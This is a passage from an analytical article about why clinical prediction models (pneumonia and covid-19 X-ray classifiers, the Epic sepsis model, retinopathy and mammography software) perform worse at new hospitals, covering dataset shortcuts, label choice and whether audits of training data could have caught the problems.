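It is useful to ask whether a dollar of spending represents the same amount of illness in every group of patients. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes close to requiring this check, because manufacturers must write down what they assume their data measure and examine the data for bias. For the risk score, the written assumption would have been something like "spending measures the need for care". Researchers had documented unequal access to care for at least two decades, and a reader who knew this could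 have objected immediately, but one who didn't might have approved the assumption, as the actuaries in effect did.

Testing the assumption requires a second measure of need, such as chronic conditions or blood tests, but it can take little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applied a data-level test called AEquity to the same problem, using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels, and could identify the least biased one. However, someone had to supply the alternative labels first, and a developer who is satisfied with cost as the label has no reason to do so. The inputs are open to the same doubt, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how the choice of risk factors matters in the care-management case.

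### Pneumonia models from three hospital systems

A cost label is misleading in much the same way wherever access to care is unequal. Chest X-ray models have a different weakness, which may appear only when a model is used at another hospital.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center supplied 112,120, of which 1.2% were labeled as pneumonia. The share was 34.2% among the 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.0% among the 3,807 from Indiana University's network. The researchers trained neural networks on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, and kept the Indiana images for external validation. The table gives each network's AUROC on patients who were not in its training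 data.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained on data from a single hospital did significantly worse at the other large hospital. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so a moderate drop could easily have gone unnoticed.

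The network trained on both hospitals (bottom row) scored 0.931 on their pooled patients, but only 0.733 on the NIH patients and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients separately. The pooled score can be higher than both because the AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. Many pairs in the pooled data contain one patient from each hospital, and the one with pneumonia nearly always comes from Mount Sinai. Ranking patients only by their hospital, without using the images, scored 0.861. Zech and colleagues added this check only after outside reviewers had seen their analysis.

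A developer with these two hospitals' data could have run a proper internal validation and reported 0.931 in good faith. The same network scored 0.815 in Indiana. That was still the highest of the three Indiana scores, so pooling the hospitals' data may have improved the model somewhat while greatly inflating its internal score.

The network could use the hospital to make predictions only if it could recognise the hospital from the image. The researchers trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, which looked different at different hospitals. Cropping out the tokens would probably not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images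 into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

### How pooling two hospitals teaches a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Zech and colleagues tested whether differences in prevalence between hospitals create shortcuts. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

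| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUROC on both hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When prevalence was equal, the network performed about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals whose data it was trained on. As prevalence became more unequal, the network appeared to improve in internal validation but performed worse in Indiana. The decline in Indiana is less certain than the internal rise because there were few cases there.

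The second row shows how this happens. Mount Sinai and NIH each contribute 10,000 patients, with 900 cases at Mount Sinai and 100 at NIH. A network that has learned nothing about the images does best by predicting 5% for everyone. Training penalises each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome, and this constant prediction has an average penalty of 0.199.

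Now suppose the network learns to tell the two hospitals' metal tokens apart. It can then predict 9% for one token and 1% for the other, which cuts the average penalty by 10%, to 0.179, without using any information about the lungs. Pneumonia is a faint and variable pattern, whereas a token looks much the same from one image to the next. Because training keeps whatever reduces the penalty, the network is likely to keep using the token.

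The network also learns what pneumonia looks like, and it combines that evidence with the patient's hospital. The odds of pneumonia are 9 to 91 at Mount Sinai and 1 to 99 at NIH, so a network that fits the data well gives a Mount Sinai patient about ten times the odds of an NIH patient with identical lungs. This difference is correct for these 20,000 people. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) describes it as a general consequence of ordinary training, which calibrates a model to the prevalence in each group that it can recognise.

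The shortcut then raises the model's score in internal validation, because the test patients come from the same two hospitals in the same proportions. In this set, ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUROC of about 0.71.

The shortcut doesn't work in Indiana. Some images there resemble Mount Sinai's in contrast or marker style, so the network raises those patients' predicted risk, even though the resemblance has nothing to do with their lungs. The resemblance varies from image to image, so it distorts the ranking of patients as well as the calibration, and the AUROC falls. If every Indiana image resembled Mount Sinai's to the same degree, only the calibration would suffer.

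The same problem can arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network identified whether portable X-rays came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, with air appearing white. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images by hand.

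A checklist might have caught some of this. The most important warning, a pneumonia prevalence of 34.2% at one hospital and 1.2% at the other, appears in an ordinary descriptive table. A careful check of the labels might also have found that the software labelling Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist only raised it as a possibility. That standard was looser than at the other two sources and may have widened the gap in prevalence. A check for representativeness, however, could have given false reassurance, because two hospitals cover a wider range of patients than one.

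Even an assessor who noticed the gap would have needed to know that a network can identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study of whether such networks worked on X-rays from other hospitals, so few assessors in 2017 would have thought to ask. Now an assessor can routinely ask for the outcome rate by hospital and the score of a model that predicts from the hospital alone. The scanners would be harder to detect, because an assessor would have to know which department took each image or go through the images as the researchers did.

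### Newer networks and the chest drain

The networks in the 2018 study are old, and their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do, but the mechanism still occurs in newer networks. Kina and Petersen studied pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. They built training data in which 75% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and most of the patients without a pneumothorax did not.

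On test patients who followed this pattern, a conventional network had an AUROC of 0.995. On patients who broke it, the AUROC was 0.23, far worse than guessing. The network usually ranked people with a drain and no pneumothorax above people with an untreated pneumothorax, who most need an alert. The test sets had only 100 images in total, but repeating the training ten times gave similar results.

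Kina and Petersen also tried two medical foundation models, large networks that other developers had trained on many images. They left these networks unchanged and trained only a small final part to recognise pneumothorax. The models performed better overall but still relied on the drain. If a drain is visible and predicts the label, ordinary training does not discourage the final part from using it.

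They had more success by recalibrating the conventional network's predictions as though pneumothorax were equally common with and without a drain. This brought the AUROC to 0.73 both for patients with a drain and for those without, which suggests that the network had learned real signs of the disease but had given the drain too much weight. But applying the correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, so someone must have identified the shortcut beforehand.

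Other recent work supports this. *RoentMod* (2025) introduced a tool that adds a sign of disease to an existing X-ray, and its results indicate that current models trained to detect many conditions at once may use one finding as a clue to another. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists text markers, visible devices and traces of image processing among the features that models can exploit in public collections. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports tests on four such collections. No network design was consistently robust, and the characteristics of the data mattered more than the design.

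The drain is harder to find by inspecting the data than the hospital token. Doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so even a perfectly representative dataset will contain the correlation between the two. External validation may miss the problem too, as Zech and colleagues warned, because a model that relies on drains can also perform well at a new hospital where treated patients have them. A radiologist who asks when during treatment the X-ray was taken is most likely to catch it.

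### COVID-19 images from separate sources

In 2020 researchers hurried to build networks to diagnose covid-19 from chest images. Many took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. In terms of the pneumonia example, the prevalence was 100% in one source and 0% in the other, so a network could classify the images by recognising their source instead of signs of disease in the lungs.

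In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach with 408 positive X-rays from scientific articles and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The network did well on held-out images from the same sources, but its performance fell by half on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem. Performance also dropped when the tests included only covid-19 cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so a difference in labelling is unlikely to explain the drop.

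To confirm that the network used irrelevant features, the researchers swapped the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative image. Putting the positive image's marker on the negative image multiplied the predicted odds of covid-19 by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

These models probably harmed few patients, if any. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors already had a laboratory test.

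An ordinary checklist would have caught data problems in published covid-19 imaging models. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed 61 papers that had passed a screening for adequate documentation, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Sixteen papers drew their comparison patients from a pneumonia dataset of children aged one to five, so their networks could separate covid-19 from other pneumonia by separating adults from children. A table of ages would have exposed this. Another paper claimed external validation on a dataset that contained both of its training datasets. A record of where the images came from would have shown the overlap. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a network identified an image's source with an AUROC of at least 0.92 after researchers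 removed the lungs from the image.

DeGrave and colleagues' second dataset would have been more likely to pass certification. Its positive and negative images came from the same Spanish region, and a single research team had published both collections, so the researchers expected fewer shortcuts. But a network trained on this dataset also performed well on internal test data and poorly on external data. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods. These differences would have appeared in the dataset's documentation, but the researchers knew about them and still did not expect the result.

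Some tests check a dataset directly for shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each detect one known type of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast between positive and negative images. The networks found both differences in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists assembled, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals curated. This is encouraging evidence for careful curation, but the method finds only the types of shortcut that people already know to look for.

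One of the three clean datasets was BIMCV, a Spanish collection that also supplied the positive images for DeGrave and colleagues' second dataset. The two results need not conflict, because DeGrave and colleagues took their negative images from a different collection, and combining two sound collections can create a shortcut that neither contains. Certifying each collection separately would not have covered the combined dataset.

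## The Epic sepsis alert at hospitals that did not build it

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example of a clinical model that did much worse at a new hospital than its developer had reported. Its label was doubtful, like that of the risk score that predicted spending. Some of its inputs also reflected treatment patients had already received, as the chest drains did in the pneumothorax images.

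### What the model predicted and how it spread

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell sepsis from other illnesses in the first hours, so a reliable early alert would help.

Epic Systems' sepsis model runs inside its health record software, which 56% of American hospitals and health systems use, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The first version of the model was a regression formula with fixed weights. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019) lists the model's inputs as demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to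 20 minutes, and each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert.

Epic trained the model on pooled records from three health systems it did not name. It counted patients as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, a doctor at Michigan who evaluated the model, pointed out that Epic had in effect trained it to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

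The University of Colorado's health system had a licence for the model by 2017, and hundreds of hospitals went on to use it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* recounts that the Michigan researchers could still find no published independent validation in 2021. The Colorado paper had come out two years earlier, but at least one of its authors worked for Epic.

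Epic supplied the model without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. Since 2016, American law has exempted some software from device rules if it only supports a clinician's decision and the clinician can check the reasons for its advice. No regulator or outside assessor had therefore certified the training data, so the model's failure is not evidence that certification predicts performance poorly. The case is still useful for examining what went wrong and whether someone inspecting the data would have noticed.

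### The Michigan evaluation

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and their colleagues published their evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan's academic hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by federal surveillance criteria, or by a diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. By this definition, patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

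Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan it was 0.63.

Michigan's alert fired at a score of 6 or more. Patients reached that score in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and had sepsis in 843 of them. That gives a PPV of 12%, so a doctor had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.

Many of the true alerts were also of limited use. Only 183 of the stays with a true alert involved a patient who had not received antibiotics promptly. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the septic patients the model missed.

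### Nine hospitals and sicker patients

One hospital could be an exception. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. The study period includes the worst of the pandemic, which may have affected some of the nine hospitals more than others.

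The AUROC tends to fall when patients are more alike. In an emergency department, a patient without sepsis may have a sprained ankle, but one in intensive care may have low blood pressure and failing kidneys for some other reason, and so look much like a patient with sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of Epic's model and reported an AUROC of 0.90 for predictions in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

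The variables that help identify sepsis can also differ between wards. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examined nine services within a single institution. In the emergency department, 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Some of that difference could come from sample size, since services with fewer patients yield fewer significant results. But common markers such as white blood cell counts and creatinine did not distinguish septic patients from others in some services, and only lactate did so in all nine. A formula with one fixed weight per input cannot adjust for these differences between services.

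### Several definitions of sepsis

Doctors have no single test for sepsis, so researchers identify it by applying rules to patients' medical records. Three sets of rules are common in the United States. Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Researchers use records of cultures and antibiotics to detect suspected infections. SEP-1, the basis of Medicare's hospital quality measure, requires signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses for surveillance, requires sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

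To measure how much the choice of definition matters, Dutta and colleagues ran the later version of the model on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in and around Boston, and evaluated the same scores against each definition. The PPVs are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
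| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Every row uses the same patients and the same model, but the AUROC varies by 0.09 and the number of septic patients by a factor of about 2.5. A hospital would have to decide which of these groups it wants to find before it could judge whether the model works.

The evidence on definitions is less clear for the original version because it comes from different hospitals. Dutta and colleagues cite a test by Cull and others that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, roughly as Epic had, and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. He and Epic disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and the disagreement about when it begins mattered a great deal.

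### Orders that record a doctor's suspicion

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2.00 pm and orders antibiotics and a lactate test. At 2.15 the model recalculates the patient's score with those orders in the record, and the score crosses the alert threshold. At 2.50 the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluation that counts every score before 2.50 will credit the model with 35 minutes' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the alert.

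Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the original model's accuracy came from cases like this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis. In 84.8% of the septic stays, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

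| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model does no better than chance. Blood culture orders made the most difference, with an AUROC of 0.53 when only scores from before the order were counted, compared with 0.61 for fluid orders. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" (*Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, Becker's Hospital Review).

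Only part of the fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 should be attributed to copied suspicion, because less data is available earlier in a stay. Septic patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when treatment began, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. By rough subtraction, 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 fall could come from having earlier and thinner data, and the remaining 0.06 from its reliance on orders. This split is uncertain because a worried nurse may measure vital signs more often, so the comparison model may also reflect suspicion of sepsis.

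The first row of the table may be the most informative for anyone interested in new sites. Using Michigan's own patients and definition of sepsis, the researchers got a higher AUROC than Epic had ever claimed just by counting late scores. So the gap between Epic's figure and the 2021 result may have little to do with Michigan's patients. The model might have looked nearly as weak at the three health systems that supplied Epic's data if Epic had counted only early scores there, but nobody has published that test.

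Reliance on orders can still cause problems when a model moves to another hospital. If one hospital orders lactate only when a doctor is worried and another orders it for everyone with a fever, an order is much stronger evidence of sepsis at the first. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how predictive such information can be. It cites work on 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

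### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Its spokesperson told TechTarget that the model, used in real time, would probably have identified the 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The company also objected that the researchers had chosen a threshold that flagged many patients, and had left out the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model.

The 183 patients are a real benefit, but they amount to only one for every 38 alerts. The complaint about the threshold is weaker, because Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and changing the threshold doesn't change the AUROC. Hospitals could tune when the alert fired but not how the model ranked patients, because the first version's weights were fixed.

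Epic argued more convincingly when it compared its model with older tools, which also raise many false alarms. The company said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* that its model flagged 27% fewer patients than a common set of inflammation criteria while finding more of those with sepsis. Cull and colleagues reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after their hospital introduced an alert based on the model. Dutta and colleagues doubt this result because the hospital identified sepsis from billing codes and may simply have begun to record milder cases. Another team, whose work Kamran and colleagues cite, found that patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when their hospital used the model.

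### The version trained on each hospital's own data

Epic released a second version in 2022, replacing the formula with a large set of decision trees and the billing codes with the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis. According to a company statement in the AI Incident Database, that definition did not exist when Epic developed the first model. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents that Epic also began to recommend that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it.

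*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent evaluation so far. The team, which includes Andrew Wong from the 2021 study, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained the model locally. Because each hospital uses its own threshold, the team compared the systems using whichever score caught 60% of septic patients at each one.

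| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | AUROC before clinicians' first order | Score that catches 60% | PPV at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

Epic's own tests of this version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures proved accurate. The original version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version scored higher at every site. The new version also performed nearly as well when the researchers counted only the scores it produced before a clinician first ordered an antibiotic, lactate test or culture.

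Comparing these figures with the 0.63 from 2021 overstates the progress, however, because the new study includes people who visited the emergency department and went home. The median stay at Emory and MetroHealth was 0.2 days, or about five hours. Including such patients can raise the AUROC. In Dutta and colleagues' study, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 among patients whom doctors admitted from the emergency department, a group closer to the one in the 2021 study.

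The study also leaves out septic patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a completed blood count, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour. These patients made up 30.1% of septic encounters at Michigan. Counting them all as missed would lower the alert's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Live alerts may also have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis, although the sepsis rate did not change noticeably after the switch.

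Dutta and colleagues avoided that last problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They too found no decline for Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before antibiotic or culture orders, and concluded that the second version did not depend on clinicians' recognition of sepsis. But counting only scores from before the first lactate order cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, which is harder to reconcile with that conclusion and is a much larger fall than at any of the four health systems. The Sepsis-3 definition also still depends on clinicians, because patients must get both a culture and antibiotics to be counted as having Sepsis-3 in the data.

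There is little evidence that the improvement came from local training. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the general version, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. Its AUROC was 0.86, well inside the range for locally trained versions. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the new label and the new algorithm. A proper test would run the general and local versions on the same patients, which none of these teams did.

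Tuttle and colleagues also showed that the usual way of scoring such models overstates their performance. Using only each patient's highest score gave an AUROC of 0.86. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with the same eight-hour horizon. Local training could explain some of that gap, but so could the scoring method. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so a model could not raise its AUROC by giving higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis appears.

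Sepsis models can perform well at hospitals that did not build them. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that Duke University's Sepsis Watch kept an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960 across 205,005 encounters in the emergency departments of another health system. In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations still used the first version of its sepsis model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second for live predictions.

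### What an audit of the training data could have found

Suppose that an assessor had examined the data from the three original health systems before the first sale.

The use of billing codes to identify sepsis and the rule for dating its onset would have been the easiest faults to find. Both are assumptions about what the data measure, which Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to write down. Doctors already knew that hospitals bill for sepsis inconsistently, and an assessor could have checked the codes without data from Michigan by asking clinicians to review a sample of records. The assessor should also have objected immediately to dating onset from when a clinician acts, because the product was meant to warn clinicians before that point.

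Antibiotics would have appeared in the list of inputs, but a standard audit could easily have approved them. The orders were accurate and complete, and they were available to the model when it made its predictions. Yang and colleagues stress that such inputs will pass the usual check for leakage, which looks for information from after the time of prediction. To expose the problem, an assessor would have needed to run the model and discard every score that followed a clinician's first order, which is possible with the original data alone. *Early detection of sepsis utilizing deep learning on electronic health record event* (2019) proposed checking whether antibiotics or blood cultures had preceded each prediction, two years before the Michigan evaluation. But a certificate that covered only the dataset would not include such a test of the model's behaviour.

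Case mix is different because it depends on the hospital buying the model. An audit could have described how ill the patients at the three health systems were and how many had cancer. But a hospital could have compared its own patients with that description only if Epic had published it, and nobody had measured which differences mattered until the nine-hospital study. A hospital still could not use the description to decide where to set its alert. After Michigan and Emory had each trained the same product on their own records, the score that caught 60% of septic patients was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Each could find its score only by running the model on its own patients.

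## Image-reading products in new clinics: diabetic eye disease and breast screening

The Epic sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals with almost no independent testing, and it predicted a condition that doctors define in several ways. By contrast, developers of software that reads medical images usually test it on tens of thousands of images, regulators review it before sale, and a panel of specialists or a biopsy can settle what an image shows. Screening for diabetic eye disease and for breast cancer are among the best-studied uses. Even so, some products that did well in tests have failed in new clinics, while others have succeeded.

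### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. Early treatment can prevent blindness, so health services regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and refer anyone with signs of disease to a specialist. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok.

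Google developed a deep-learning system that grades these photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested it on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The system detected more of the cases that needed referral than the programme's human graders did. It also had a European CE mark, which Thailand accepted. But every photograph in the test was "gradable", or clear enough to judge, so the test did not show how the system would perform on unclear ones.

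Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. Nurses had previously assessed the photographs themselves, with varying skill, and sent them to an ophthalmologist for review. The new system could give an answer while the patient was still there, but it rejected about a fifth of the photographs for falling below a set quality. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim or blurred. When the system rejected a photograph, it advised referring the patient to a specialist, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in the photograph.

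A strict limit on image quality makes medical sense, because software that grades a dark photograph may miss disease. In these clinics, however, the limit meant that people had to make extra trips to see specialists, whose time the system was supposed to save.

The system was accurate when it did give an answer. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) followed 7,651 Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020, with regional specialists checking every image as a safety measure. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, accepts this as evidence that the system is robust but argues that the study left important questions about the system's effect on care unanswered.

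The prospective study finished enrolling patients before Beede and colleagues published, so its good result doesn't show that Google had fixed the problems the nurses described. Both findings can be true of the same product, because a system can reject poor photographs and still read the rest accurately. Poor photographs are more likely to affect the number of referrals. The study referred 31.5% of its patients, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as retinopathy.

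### Seven commercial products on the same photographs

Tests of different products usually use different patients, which makes their results hard to compare. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, avoided this by running seven algorithms on the same 311,604 images. The images, including poor-quality ones, came from 23,724 American veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. The researchers told the companies beforehand which camera and image format to expect, so the companies could adjust their software.

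All seven algorithms had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use. One had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), four were in use abroad while their makers waited for an FDA decision, and several had a CE mark. Their sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%, measured against the original grades of the veterans' images.

The 51% is the share of visits calling for a referral that the algorithm flagged, not the share of diseased eyes it detected. A visit called for a referral if the patient had any retinopathy, however mild, or if the photographs were ungradable. In Seattle, 3,537 of the 6,527 visits that called for a referral did so only because the photographs were ungradable. An algorithm that graded such a photograph as healthy therefore lost sensitivity, whether or not the eye had any disease. Many health systems also refer patients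 only if they have moderate or worse retinopathy, so some of the products may have been built for an easier task.

Results for severe disease are more worrying because they exclude bad photographs and mild cases. Experts regraded a sample of 735 visits. Among the gradable images, the people who originally graded the veterans' images had caught every case of moderate or worse retinopathy. Three algorithms did about as well, but another missed 25.6% (11 of 43) of the cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage. With so few cases, the true rate could be a good deal lower or higher, but a health service would not accept even half that rate.

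These results show that approval for sale does not make products interchangeable. They are less informative about training data, because most of the companies had published little about how they trained their algorithms and Lee and colleagues had agreed not to disclose which company made which algorithm. Nobody outside the study can therefore check whether the best performers had the best data. Only five of the 23 invited companies took part, and the maker of the first product the FDA cleared was not one of the five. According to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, that product had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for more-than-mild retinopathy in its own trial of 900 patients.

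### A software upgrade at Scottish breast screening units

The British breast screening programme X-rays the breasts of women, mostly aged 50 to 70, every three years. Two people read each set of images, called a mammogram, and another reader usually settles disagreements. If the readers suspect cancer, they recall the woman for more tests.

Researchers in Aberdeen tested Mia, a CE-marked product from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 breast screening examinations carried out by the Grampian region's health service between 2016 and 2019. Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recall above a threshold, which Kheiron had set at 0.1117. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% that the screening service had recalled.

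Mia still ranked the women very well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but its threshold was wrong for these machines. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, which made all five machines in Grampian. But the company had never evaluated Mia on the Hologic model used there, the Selenia Dimensions, only on others such as an older Hologic machine. An assessor who checked whether the data covered the main manufacturers would have been satisfied.

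Kheiron then used a sample of local examinations with known outcomes to choose a new threshold of 0.2938. This reduced recalls, but when the researchers plotted them by month, the rate jumped on four of the machines, each at a different date. Using information stored with the images, they traced each jump to a change in the machine's own software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. Monthly recall rates were between 8.3% and 13.2% with the old version and between 23.8% and 38.6% with the new one.

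Mia itself had not changed. The first human reader's recall rate stayed in roughly the same range, so the upgrade did not make the images harder for people to read. A change in the region's population or in the season is unlikely to explain the jumps, because they came at different times.

### Why a small change in scores can triple recalls

Nearly everyone screened is healthy, and many healthy women score just below the threshold. If every score rises slightly, a large number of these women cross it.

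A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose healthy women's scores follow a bell curve, and the scores of women with cancer follow the same curve shifted towards higher scores, giving an AUROC of 0.95. Of 10,000 women, 80 have cancer, as in Grampian, and the threshold is set so that the software flags 10% of healthy women. A change in the machine then raises every score by the same amount, measured in standard deviations of the healthy women's scores.

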